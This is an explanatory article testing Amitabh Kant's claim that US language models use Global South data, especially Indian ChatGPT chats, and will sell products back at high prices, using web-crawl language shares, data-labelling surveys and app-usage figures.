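# Amitabh Kant's claim that US AI models are trained on Global South data and sold back

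## What Amitabh Kant said in New Delhi

On 17 February 2026 Amitabh Kant, a former senior Indian government official, said in New Delhi that the language models behind services such as ChatGPT were improving by using data from the Global South, and that their makers would later sell products to the same countries at a very high price. He wanted India and other developing countries to have their own models, improved with their own data. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. The Global South is a mainly political grouping of the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, of which India is the most populous.

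Kant was speaking at the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and companies held from 16 to 21 February. It drew delegations from more than 100 countries and was the first summit in its series to be held in a Global South country. The series began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain with a focus on AI safety. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in a collection for the research centre Carnegie India, trace its shift since then from safety to "impact".

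Kant spoke on a panel of just under an hour on the second morning. The press called it "AI for India's Next Billion", while *AI for the Next Billion* (2026), from the Indian research institute the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), lists it under a slightly different title. It was about what AI would mean for the young countries of Asia and Africa, so training data was at most a side issue. *India gives 33% more data to ChatGPT than US* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, names the other panellists as Amandeep Singh Gill of the United Nations, Arunabha Ghosh of CEEW, Claire Melamed and Kunalika Gautam of the UN Foundation, Ruchira Goyal of Sustainable Food Systems, and Safiya Husain of Karya, an Indian organisation that pays low-income workers to produce data for AI systems.

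Business Today printed the fullest quotation of the remark. Kant said that "we are providing more data than the US" to OpenAI and ChatGPT, and he put the difference at 33 per cent. He said that language models were improving because of data from the Global South, and that the companies would build businesses on these "refined" models and "sell you products at a very high cost tomorrow". He said it was therefore important that models built by India or the Global South be "made better on their own data".

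Kant's complaint about data took up only a small part of his time and belonged to a larger worry about who gains from AI. The rest of what he said was mostly about inequality. Sharma (2026), in *Global South should make own AI models using local data*, reported that he worried the speed of AI development and the scale of investment could produce a highly unequal society, and that he judged the technology by whether it reaches people below the poverty line and improves their learning, health and nutrition. He said a system that works in only a few languages would exclude a large part of the population. He also proposed a public layer for AI, modelled on India's shared digital identity and payment systems, with private firms competing on top. In a post on X, quoted in The Statesman's *Amitabh Kant urges Global South including India to build indigenous AI models*, he wrote that AI that fails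 farmers, frontline workers or people with slow connections is "not fit for purpose".

Kant's career explains some of the attention his remark received. He entered the Indian Administrative Service in 1980 and ran the central government's industrial policy department from 2014 to 2016, when it launched the Make in India and Startup India campaigns. He then headed NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, until 2022. Afterwards he was India's sherpa for the G20 group of large economies, negotiating on the prime minister's behalf before its summits. *G20 Sherpa Amitabh Kant steps down after 45 years of public service* (Saha, 2025) reported his departure from that post in June 2025. He spoke on the panel as a private citizen, but several reports, including ANI's, still gave sherpa as his current job, which makes the remark look like Indian government policy.

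### "Refined" and "trained"

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from text gathered mainly from the web, books and code. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples, ratings of its answers and automatic rewards. User data is what people type, upload or rate while using an AI service. It differs from published text, and if a developer trains on it at all, it fits most naturally in post-training.

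Kant's quoted words fit user data best. He said that the models were "getting refined" and "getting better", and his one example was ChatGPT, which has a very large number of Indian users. Those users provide data to ChatGPT every time they type a question, whereas it would be odd to say that people who write Indian web pages provide data to ChatGPT in particular.

Much of the press reported the claim differently. Business Today opened its report, above the quotation, by saying that American companies were building the biggest models on the Global South's data. Zee Business' *India AI Summit 2026* said the models behind ChatGPT were "trained on vast amounts of data" from India and other developing countries, and Republic's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) said developing nations were paying for technologies "built using their own data".

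These are much stronger claims. A model gets better with Indian user data if some of that data is used in training and improves the model at all. But for companies to have built the model on the Global South's data, that data must be a large or indispensable part of all the training data, including the data used in pre-training. The number of ChatGPT users in a country is not evidence about that.

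The stronger wording goes beyond Kant's quoted words at the summit, but it is close to what he has said elsewhere, so it would be unfair to blame the difference entirely on careless reporting. In October 2025 he wrote that companies were using Indian data "to train" their models. He may not have had the stages of training in mind on either occasion. Both readings therefore need testing, and they need different evidence.

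Kant said that India provides 33 per cent more data than the United States, but two outlets misreported the figure as India's share of the data. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models, Says Amitabh Kant* reported that India alone contributes nearly 33 per cent of the data that global companies use to refine language models. Zee Business wrote that India contributes 33 per cent of the data, "more than the United States does".

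The two statements mean different things. If India provides 33 per cent more than the United States, it provides about four units for every three American ones, but that doesn't determine its share of the total. India's share would be 57 per cent if no other country provided anything, and about 5 per cent if the rest of the world provided ten times as much as the two together. A reader who saw only the Outlook Business version would think that a third of the material came from India, which Kant did not say.

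Sharma's paraphrase also differs slightly from the Business Today quotation, in which Kant said that technology firms "will", not "could", sell at high prices later. The phrase "sold back", which has become the usual summary of Kant's position, comes from his earlier writing and does not appear in that quotation.

### How the argument developed

Kant has not always wanted India to build large language models (LLMs). At a conference in October 2024, he said that AI should improve human development "in place of creating LLMs", according to NDTV's *AI Is Inevitable, Will Bring In New Kinds Of Jobs*.

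By early March 2025 he was in favour of AI models under Indian control. At the launch of a report on India's digital economy he said, according to Outlook Business' *India Can't be US, China's Colony*, "We cannot be colonies of the USA and China." The line resembles his New Delhi argument, but the reason he gave was that such models would preserve the country's history and culture. He was also optimistic about cost, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model despite American restrictions, and he expected whoever made AI widely available to win the race. A month later, Outlook Business' *India Should Embrace Open-Source AI Models* reported that he was urging Indian start-ups to use open-source technology while others spent billions on proprietary models. In these articles he describes a cultural and political threat and does not mention anyone taking India's data.

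Kant had made the full data argument by 1 October 2025, when the Hindustan Times published his article *Made in India AI, for India and the world* (Kant, 2025). The article began with a report that ChatGPT had more monthly active users in India than in any other country. Kant wrote that OpenAI was spending $1–2 billion a month to attract users with free services. He called this predatory pricing, which means selling below cost to capture a market and raising prices once rivals have gone. He thought American policy encouraged this because the United States sought "to import data and actively export AI". He added that the companies were training closed models on the data, and warned that without self-reliance, India might end up with AI services that ran on Indian data but were "owned by others, and then sold back to us".

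This article makes the case better than Kant's remark at the summit, which predicted the high price without giving a reason to expect it. It argues that free service brings in users, their data improves the product, competitors fail to appear, and the owner can then charge what it likes. Kant had also become more certain by the time of the summit. In October he wrote that the future "may involve" the bad outcome, and by February he was saying that the companies "will" bring it about.

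Kant had given the same warning at an awards event in Mumbai, in a speech that *Amitabh Kant's Warning*, one copy of the agency report, dates to the start of December. The fuller copy, Madhyamam's *India risks becoming dependent on sovereign AI firms*, contains what looks like the origin of the 33 per cent figure. Kant said in the speech that ChatGPT reportedly had more monthly active users in India than anywhere else, "About 33 per cent higher than even the United States". About eleven weeks later he used the same figure for data instead of users. The gap in data can be very different from the gap in users, since a person who asks one question a month and a person who pastes in documents all day each count as one monthly user. It is also unclear whether the figure is right for users.

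In the December speech, Kant also proposed a remedy that he did not mention in the quoted remarks from New Delhi. Foreign models could operate in India, but they should run on computers inside the country, and no user data should leave it. He thought this would protect privacy and bring in investment. He had reason to want the investment, since by his figures India had about 30,000 GPUs, the processors used to train and run these models, while a single partnership between OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia planned for the equivalent of five million.

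The harshest version of Kant's claim is also the least well documented. Ajay's *This is neo colonization in very stealth mode* quotes him from a public event without giving its name or date. He complained that one Indian telephone operator had partnered with the AI search company Perplexity and another with Google's Gemini, that OpenAI was working with Indian universities, and that all of them were letting data flow out for free. The companies would then be "selling it back to you at very high prices". The comparison is with colonial trade, in which raw materials were exported cheaply and finished goods were sold back at high prices. The account agrees with the October article, but it is a single report, and the argument does not depend on it.

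### The argument in steps

Put together from the summit remark and the statements that led up to it, the argument runs as follows.

1. US language models depend on data from the Global South.
2. India supplies them with more data than the United States does.
3. The companies will sell the resulting products back to these countries at a high price.
4. This is unfair, or dangerous, or both.
5. So India should build its own models.

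In New Delhi, Kant stated the second and third steps outright, though he stated the second only about ChatGPT and the third as a prediction. The first step is slightly stronger than what he said, because a model can improve by using some data without depending on it.

Kant left the fourth step almost entirely implicit. He came closest to stating it in a sentence in ANI's report, which says that the contribution of the Global South must translate into benefits for its people. That sentence is about fairness, but he raises the danger in other statements, where he speaks of colonies and national security. On the fifth step, headlines reported that he called on India to build its own models. That is surely his view, but in the quoted sentence he takes the building for granted and asks that the models improve on local data.

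Kant's conclusion does not depend on every step of his argument. The second step, about how much data India supplies compared with the United States, could be false with little effect. If India supplied half as much, its people would have the same grievance with a less striking number. Only the complaint of unfairness needs the first step, because it is about an unrewarded contribution. The complaint of danger holds either way, because a country that relies on a foreign supplier for an essential service is exposed to that supplier whether or not its citizens' data went into the product. Showing that Indian data adds next to nothing to ChatGPT would therefore undermine the complaint of unfairness but not the complaint of danger.

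The argument's largest gap is between its fourth and fifth steps. Even if the arrangement is both unfair and dangerous, building models is only one possible response, and the argument needs a premise that it is better than the others. At the same summit, Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, shared the worry about price, but Outlook Business reported that he called for companies to charge less in poorer countries. Kant's own hosting rule from December is another alternative, since it lets the foreign models stay.

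Much also depends on what counts as India's "own" model. It could mean a model that Indian engineers train from scratch, or one they adapt to Indian languages from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second option costs far less, and Kant's praise of open source in 2025 suggests that he would accept it. In July 2026, he held that India did not need the world's biggest models, according to Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race*. That position is compatible with the fifth step only if the step is read fairly modestly.

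## What US models are trained on, and how much of it comes from the Global South

Kant's argument starts with the claim that US language models depend on data from the Global South. This could mean that the models would be somewhat worse without that data, for example at answering in Hindi, or that they would be much worse at everything. It could also mean that most of their training data comes from the Global South, which is roughly what the headlines claimed.

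Users' chats are only one source of training data. Licensed archives and recorded speech are mostly used in pre-training, along with web pages, books and code. Paid workers supply many of the examples and ratings for post-training. Text generated by other models can be used at either stage.

### Web text by language

Most pre-training text comes from web pages. One of the main sources is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly archives billions of pages and lets anyone use them. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has collected more than 300 billion pages and that typical training corpora contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models process and generate.

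The number of pages Common Crawl has in each language is far out of proportion to the number of people who speak it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) found that English has 42 per cent of the pages but 18 per cent of the world's speakers. Hindi has about 0.2 per cent of the pages and all Indian languages together have around 1 per cent, according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which presents a dataset for those languages. OBDILCI (2025), an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Hindi's share of the world's speakers at 5.68 per cent. Hindi would have nearly thirty times as many pages if they were in proportion to speakers.

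Bengali is in a similar position. Roy and Roy (2026) estimate in *Structural Silence* that it has roughly 285 million speakers and under 0.5 per cent of web content. For Swahili, the best guide is FineWeb-2, a large public collection of filtered Common Crawl pages in languages other than English. All African languages together have less than 0.5 per cent of its documents, against 13.3 per cent for Russian, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), and Swahili is one of the better represented African languages. FineWeb, its English companion, is much larger. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts it at more than 15 trillion tokens, while the languages in FineWeb-2 share about 3 trillion words. African languages have less than 0.1 per cent of the documents in the two collections combined.

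OBDILCI estimates that Hindi makes up 3.77 per cent of all web content, about nineteen times the Common Crawl figure, and English only 20 per cent, with a margin of error of a fifth either way. The gap is so large partly because OBDILCI estimates what exists on the web, while Common Crawl counts what it has collected. Common Crawl wrote in December 2024 that its data "has always been biased towards English content". *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) explains that Common Crawl has been gathering addresses of pages in other languages since October 2024. Popularity also matters, since OBDILCI finds that only 0.75 per cent of pages on the million most visited sites are in Hindi and 0.33 per cent in Bengali.

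The lower figure is more relevant to Kant's argument, because a model cannot be trained on a page that no crawler collects. But the largest companies also run their own crawlers, which may collect more Hindi text than Common Crawl does.

To see what 0.2 per cent amounts to, suppose that a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens and takes Hindi at its share of Common Crawl's pages:

10,000,000,000,000 × 0.002 = 20,000,000,000

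That is 20 billion tokens of Hindi, more than four times the 4.3 billion tokens that *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counts in a copy of Wikipedia with 6.4 million articles. It is still a very small part of the corpus. English, at the 46 per cent that *Chitrakshara* gives, would have 4.6 trillion tokens, or 230 for every Hindi one. Under OBDILCI's estimate instead of Common Crawl's, Hindi would have 377 billion.

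This calculation uses the share of pages as the share of tokens, which is only roughly right. Pages differ in length, and the software that cuts text into tokens usually breaks Indian scripts into more pieces than English. Roy and Roy give the example of a short phrase that takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali. A token count therefore overstates how well Bengali, and probably Hindi, is represented. Developers can also change the proportions on purpose by filtering some languages heavily or repeating scarce text.

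### Why language is a poor guide to country

The amount of text in Indian languages doesn't show how much text comes from India, because many Indians write in English. By one common estimate, about 270 million Indians speak English, more than in any other country except the United States. In *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, English appeared in 58 per cent of the sampled comments from India, 67 per cent of those from Kenya and 82 per cent of those from Nigeria. These figures include comments that mix languages and come from 1,000 comments per country on a single subject, so they are only a rough guide to how people write in general. They still suggest that much of the data from India contains English.

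Other languages cause the opposite problem. French text comes from Senegal as well as France, and Spanish text from Mexico as well as Spain. More Portuguese text online probably comes from the Global South than from Europe, since Common Crawl found five times as many pages under Brazil's .br domain as under Portugal's .pt in March 2025.

Counting training documents by country is difficult because web pages aren't labelled with their authors' nationality. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to assign a country to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, using only web addresses. They could do this for about 26 per cent of the documents, and with high confidence for fewer than 8 per cent. Even the high-confidence labels matched the country declared by the page only 41 per cent of the time, and the location of the server only 22 per cent of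 the time. They warn against reading the labels as the location of authors.

Their results still show how much a count by language can miss. They linked 20.5 million English documents to Middle Africa, but only 1.6 million in the region's other main languages. They also compared the mix of topics in English pages from India and the United States, and found a difference dozens of times larger than random variation would produce. There seems to be a large body of distinctly Indian text in English, which the 1 per cent figure for Indian languages leaves out.

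Common Crawl publishes a cruder count of pages by the ending of the web address. In early 2026, African country endings had 0.61 per cent of pages, up from 0.24 per cent in 2016. South American endings had 2.97 per cent, up from 0.81, and Asian endings had 8.89 per cent, up from 2.48. European endings had 29.70 per cent. Individual countries' shares are small. In March 2025, India's .in had 0.65 per cent, and the endings for Nigeria and the Philippines had 0.06 per cent each. The American ending, .us, had only 0.18 per cent, but this understates the American share of the web because American sites mostly use .com. Together, .com and .net have 45 per cent of all pages.

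These figures allow a rough estimate for the Global South as a whole. Africa, South America and Asia without Japan account for 9.9 per cent of all pages, and 22 per cent of the pages whose web address ending can be matched to a continent. The Global South's share of the remaining pages is probably lower than 22 per cent, because they include nearly all the American pages. Its share of the whole crawl, including China, is therefore probably between 10 and 20 per cent, though the upper limit is uncertain because many Indian and Chinese sites also use .com.

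Another estimate of India's share uses C4, a filtered, English-only version of Common Crawl. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites a 2021 audit as finding that 51.3 per cent of C4's content was on servers in the United States and 3.4 per cent in India, the second-largest share. The original audit appears to give the Indian figure as a percentage of the American count, which would make India's share about 1.7 per cent. English is a little under half of Common Crawl, so Indian-hosted English would be around 1 per cent of the whole crawl. Adding another 1 per cent for Indian languages brings India's share to about 2 per cent.

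This estimate mixes different years and filters, and it misses every Indian site that runs on an American server. The true figure could easily be two or three times as high, but India has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would still be underrepresented. Filtering can widen the gap. The English C4, for example, leans heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

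Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including much of social media. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, argues that the vast majority of Indians' digital data sits inside platforms owned by foreign technology companies. A company that trains on posts from its own platform could have much more Indian material than any public crawl suggests, and outsiders could not count it.

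### Books, code, speech and synthetic text

Very little is public about where the books in pre-training data come from, and only slightly more about the academic writing. Owusu (2026), in *Africa-Papers*, puts African scholarship at less than 0.5 per cent of pre-training tokens. Owusu built a dataset to fill that gap and so has a reason to stress it, but the dataset's size makes the claim believable. Its more than 844,000 papers contain about 10 billion tokens, so adding them all to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would raise the African share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

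Code may be India's largest contribution. AI developers take much of their training code from public repositories on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work. Suri reports that India's developer community on GitHub is the second largest in the world and may overtake the American one by 2028. The number of developers doesn't show India's share of the training code, because a student who uploads homework and an engineer who maintains a widely used library each count as one. Language statistics still miss a real Indian contribution, because most code looks the same whoever wrote it.

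Companies also license archives from publishers. Most of the deals they have announced are with American and European news organisations, so licensing probably raises the Global North's share of the training data.

The best evidence on speech and video is a 2024 audit of text, speech and video datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI datasets come from. South American data made up less than 0.2 per cent on average and showed no sign of growing, according to the summary in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025). That is far below the nearly 3 per cent of web pages whose addresses have a South American ending. Both figures may be right, because South Americans can appear in datasets assembled elsewhere even though few groups in South America assemble their own.

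A growing share of training data is synthetic text generated by other models. Wilson and colleagues cite Phi-4, a Microsoft model pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens, around 40 per cent of them synthetic. That would leave about 6 trillion tokens written by people. If Hindi made up 0.2 per cent of those, it would account for 12 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion if people had written the whole corpus. Synthetic text has no country of origin in any useful sense. It derives from the data its model was trained on, so it retains some trace of the Global South's writing, but nobody can say how much.

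### Paid labelling and rating

Unlike with the sources above, the volume of paid work is a poor measure of its importance. A few hundred thousand ratings are very little data compared with trillions of tokens, but they can help turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions politely. People in Kenya, India and the Philippines have done much of this work. They label images and text, compare a model's answers, write examples, and mark violent or sexual material so that a model can learn to avoid it.

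The most detailed recent evidence is from Kenya, where Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in December 2025. They reached the workers through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective. Of the 134, 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content, 52 cleaned data and 33 checked user preferences. Seventy-nine said they had worked directly for a large technology company, and 51 named OpenAI.

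The most common pay was $200–300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. About half of the workers said they worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker earning $250 a month for 50-hour weeks would make a little over a dollar an hour. Sixty of the 134 workers saw graphic material every day, and the survey found no sign that they earned more for it. These figures don't represent the whole Kenyan industry, because people who join a workers' collective may have worse jobs than other data workers or be more willing to describe them.

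Evidence on the other two countries, India and the Philippines, is thinner. Wilson and colleagues cite interviews in which annotators in India described constant surveillance and rising productivity targets. Karya, which was represented on Kant's panel, also organises such work in India. In the Philippines, much of the work has come through online platforms that pay by the task. General studies of such platforms report irregular hours, unpaid time and incomes that vary from month to month.

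The work companies buy has been changing in 2025 and 2026. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer and reward the model automatically, without a human rater. Companies have also been hiring doctors, lawyers and experienced programmers, some of them in India, to write difficult problems and example answers at much higher pay. Both changes probably make simple labelling a smaller part of post-training, though it was still by far the most common task in the Kenyan survey. Companies don't publish how much work they buy in each country, so the size of the shift is hard to judge.

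### What the companies disclose

All these estimates are indirect because US companies reveal little about what is in their training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that the detailed composition of training data is usually private. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, which has released in full Dolma, the dataset used to train its first OLMo models.

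Meta has disclosed some figures for its Llama models. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) reports that Llama 2's training data was 89.7 per cent English and about 2 per cent other human languages. Most of the rest was probably code. Hindi does not seem to have been among the languages. The multilingual share rose to 8 per cent for Llama 3. Wilson and colleagues put Llama 3.1's training data at about 15 trillion tokens. If the multilingual share was the same, all languages other than English made up about 1.2 trillion tokens in total. OpenAI published no such breakdown for GPT-4.

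These figures are a few years old. Later models are much better in many languages, so their developers may well have used more non-English data. But the Llama figures show that a developer's training mixture can have a higher share of English than the web it draws on.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market, companies have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, companies must list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text, say whether they used synthetic data or data from their own users, and give data sizes in broad bands. With a list of domains, outsiders could repeat the count by country ending for a particular model, though .com domains still wouldn't show which country the text came from. Companies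 do not have to release the data itself, or disclose how much weight they give each source or where their paid raters live.

### How much dependence there is

The claim that most of the data comes from the Global South is almost certainly false. The Global South probably supplies 10 to 20 per cent of crawled web pages, including perhaps a few per cent from India, and the known training mixtures of US models contain a higher share of English than the crawls do. Undisclosed sources such as private platforms could raise these figures, but they would have to be enormous to bring the Global South's share above half.

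Models could depend heavily on Global South data even if it is a small share of the total, and this is harder to rule out. Testing it directly would mean training the same model twice, once without any text from the Global South, and comparing the two. That would be expensive, and it would require country labels, which Al Ghussin and colleagues found hard to assign. For general abilities such as programming or reasoning in English, heavy dependence seems unlikely, because so much similar material would remain. Ratings were harder to do without when people had to supply nearly all of them, but even then companies could have hired raters in richer countries for more money, so they depended more on cheap labour than on labour from any particular place.

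Languages are the exception, because a model can only learn good Hindi, Bengali or Swahili from text that ultimately comes from people who write those languages, and nearly all of them live in the Global South or have family roots there. The 20 billion tokens in the example are a tiny share of the corpus, but they are much of what makes the model useful to a farmer in Bihar who speaks only Hindi. So models depend most on Global South data in the products that companies would sell to these countries.

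The journalist Karen Hao objects on moral grounds to calling poorer countries "data rich", arguing in *Data Rich* (2026) that the label invites others to extract their data, minerals and labour. The label is also inaccurate as a description of published text, because these countries have many people but comparatively few web pages. A claim that US models depend heavily on the region's data would therefore have to rest mainly on something other than published text. Kant's quoted words imply only that US models gain something from that data. On that reading, the first step of his argument is true, most clearly for the region's own languages.

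## Whether India gives ChatGPT more data than the United States

The second step in Kant's argument is his claim that India gives ChatGPT 33 per cent more data than the United States does. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check this. The available figures count people, app installs or website visits, with some putting India ahead and others the United States. The two countries were probably close when Kant spoke in February 2026. India has gained since then and is now more likely than not ahead, but no published evidence supports a 33 per cent lead in data.

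### How a chat becomes training data

Whether a company may train on a chat depends first on the type of account. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, that it may train on what people share with ChatGPT through personal accounts unless they opt out. This includes text, images, files and the model's replies. Opting out covers only new conversations. OpenAI also excludes Temporary Chats, which don't appear in the user's history.

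By contrast, OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans or its API unless the customer opts in. Other companies use the API to build OpenAI's models into their own products. An Indian bank could therefore run a chatbot on an OpenAI model for millions of people without giving OpenAI any training data.

Google uses chats with Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT, to develop its services and the generative models behind them, with help from human reviewers. A setting called Keep Activity governs most of this. When it is off, future chats aren't used for training unless the user sends feedback, according to Google's notice as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. In March 2025 Google said that an earlier version of the setting was on by default for adults. In May 2026 it wrote that turning the setting off does not stop it from processing chats into anonymised data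 to improve its services.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. It does not train on chats that the user has deleted, and it filters or obscures sensitive data. According to ConductAtlas's summary of Anthropic's January 2026 privacy policy, the company may train on chats unless the user opts out. Even if the user opts out, it may use chats that the user submits as feedback or that it flags for safety review.

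At all three companies, a person with a personal account who never opens the settings normally contributes training data. None of the three policies gives the share of people who opt out, overall or by country. It is probably small, because most people leave default settings alone, but those who opt out may be unusually heavy users. Reuters interviewed one of them, Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, for a story that Tuoi Tre News carried as *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025). Hassan spends three hours a day on the free ChatGPT and Gemini plans and has switched off training. Counts of Indian users include him, although he gives the companies almost no training data.

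Even when a company is allowed to train on a chat, it often has no reason to. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. A developer will also want to drop spam, near-duplicates and exchanges too short to be useful. The remaining chats are most useful in post-training, often indirectly. A user's question shows what people want from the model, and a poor rating or an irritated follow-up shows where it failed. The developer can then get a person or another model to write a better answer and train on that, so the user's own words may be only a small part of the finished example.

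### What the published figures count

Most of the 2025 estimates come from market research firms that track phone apps. Mathrubhumi's *India tops in ChatGPT installs* (2025) gives each country's share of all installs of the ChatGPT app since its launch. *India Leads ChatGPT Usage Globally, Surpasses US By A Fair Margin* (Kanchwala, 2025) gives shares of monthly users from a survey of AI trends by the American investor Mary Meeker. The Reuters story uses Sensor Tower's estimates of daily users.

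OpenAI prefers to count weekly users, which should include people on computers as well as phones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ranked India second to the United States in a newspaper column that TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* (2026) covered the day before Kant's panel. By November, the head of OpenAI's Indian business, Prabhjeet Singh, ranked India first, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The only figure for website visits is a second-hand one, which the marketing company Airefs quotes from the web analytics firm Similarweb.

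| Measure | Date | India | United States | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of app installs since launch | mid-2025 | 13.7% | 10.3% | India, by 33% |
| Share of monthly app users | mid-2025 | 13.5% | 8.9% | India, by 52% |
| Daily app users | December 2025 | 73 million | about 36 million | India, about double |
| Share of website visits | 2026 | 9.8% | 18.5% | US, by 89% |
| Weekly users | February 2026 | over 100 million | more than India | US |
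| Weekly users | November 2026 | first in the world | fewer than India | India |

India is ahead of the United States in the app figures but behind it in the website figures. This would make sense if Indians mostly use ChatGPT on their phones while many Americans also use it on a computer at work.

The Indian figures are consistent with each other. Sensor Tower found that 46 per cent of ChatGPT's monthly app users in India opened the app on a given day in November. With 73 million daily users, that implies roughly 160 million monthly users, and Altman's figure of over 100 million weekly users falls between the two, as a weekly figure should. The American figures are harder to reconcile. The United States had only about 36 million daily app users, so it could have had more weekly users than India only if many Americans used ChatGPT in a browser or only once or twice a week.

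*The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in December that India had over twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States. That conclusion seems to rest on the app estimates, and OpenAI's own count contradicted it two months later. Business Standard's *India tops global active users for AI apps; telcos to monetise* (2025) reported that Bank of America's analysts also ranked India first that month, by daily and monthly users of AI apps. Their ranking may well be right, but it covers only apps.

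Microsoft uses a different method, based on anonymised usage records from Windows computers. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) uses these records, with an adjustment for phones, to estimate the share of people in each country who use AI, then multiplies that share by the working-age population. The result is another count of users and doesn't measure how much they write.

India's lead could be larger for other companies' models, though Kant's figure was about ChatGPT. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini's app had 17 million daily users in India and 3 million in the United States, and that more than a third of Perplexity's daily users were in India.

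### A possible origin for the 33 per cent

One of the ratios matches Kant's number exactly:

13.7 ÷ 10.3 = 1.33

The install shares were public by the summer of 2025, before both speeches in which he used the figure. He may have read that India had 33 per cent more installs, recalled it in December as 33 per cent more monthly users, and turned it into 33 per cent more data by February. Each change would be easy to make while speaking without notes, but each makes the claim stronger. An install is weak evidence even of use, since someone who installed the app in 2023 and deleted it a week later still counts.

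This is a guess, because Kant names no source in the long quotation that ANI printed from the panel. Several pairs of numbers are in circulation, so one could match by luck. Meeker's monthly figures also fit what Kant said in December better, and they would have given him 52 per cent.

### What a real comparison would need

To compare the data that two countries supply, OpenAI would have to multiply five quantities for each:

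training data = users × messages per user × length of a message × share not opted out × share selected for training

All the figures in the table measure the first quantity or something close to it. A 33 per cent lead in users means a 33 per cent lead in data only if the other four quantities are equal in the two countries or their differences cancel out.

OpenAI (2025) reported in July 2025 that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, over 330 million of them (about 13.2 per cent) from the United States. OpenAI gave no figure for India, but Meeker's shares of users from about the same time allow a rough estimate. On those figures, 8.9 per cent of users were American, so the average American user sent about one and a half times as many messages as the average user worldwide. If Indian users, who made up 13.5 per cent of the total, each sent the worldwide average, they sent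 about 340 million messages a day. India's lead over the United States would then be about 2 per cent in messages, compared with 52 per cent in users.

The estimate mixes app users with messages from all devices, so it could easily be wrong by a fifth in either direction. It also assumes that Indians sent as many messages as the average user, and they may have sent fewer because so many were new. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. ChatGPT's daily users in India had grown sevenfold in the year to December 2025, helped by a free subscription, so a large share of them can't have been using it for long.

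OpenAI has better data on this than it releases. Its *Signals individual data* ranks countries by ChatGPT messages sent per inhabitant. India came 76th of 118 countries, according to *The India AI Edge 2026* (2026), which the consulting firm Zinnov wrote with OpenAI and an Indian investor. India has more than four times as many inhabitants as the United States, so it would send as many messages in total if its rate per inhabitant were a little under a quarter of the American one. The ranking doesn't show whether India's rate is above or below that level.

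The Signals data are still closer to what Kant was talking about than any count of users. They cover only personal accounts, and OpenAI (2026) says they leave out people who have opted out of training. They therefore come from nearly the same pool of chats that OpenAI may train on, apart from those of users who declare an age under 18. National totals from that pool would nearly settle whether India or the United States provides more data. By August 2026 the rankings covered 144 countries, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), but they are per person and don't give national totals.

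Indian users' messages are probably somewhat longer than those of American users. People who ask for help with code or data tend to paste in long material, and OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Indian users are at nearly three times the global median for coding questions. Paying users in India are at about four times the median for use of the data analysis tool. However, the report compares India with the median country, not with the United States. Nearly two-thirds of Indian messages are also unrelated to work, and many of those may be short.

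Intensity of ChatGPT use can differ by far more than 33 per cent. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* compares countries by how much reasoning the model does per user, which rises with the difficulty of the questions. Among more than 70 countries with many users, the leading ones use three times as much reasoning per user as the lagging ones. A typical heavy user uses seven times as much as a typical user. A few million heavy users could therefore outweigh tens of millions of occasional ones, and Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of ChatGPT's total use comes from heavy users.

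The share of data that OpenAI may use also differs between countries. Leaving out business accounts probably removes more American data than Indian data, because American firms buy more of them. That helps Kant's case. How much data individual opt-outs remove in each country is unknown.

The next table shows how easily the order changes if Kant's 33 per cent is right for users. The American total is 100, message length and opt-outs are the same for both countries, and the other two terms vary.

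| Messages per Indian user, compared with an American | Indian data if OpenAI selects equal shares | Indian data if it selects Indian chats 1.5 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 133 | 200 |
| 30 per cent fewer | 93 | 140 |
| Half as many | 67 | 100 |

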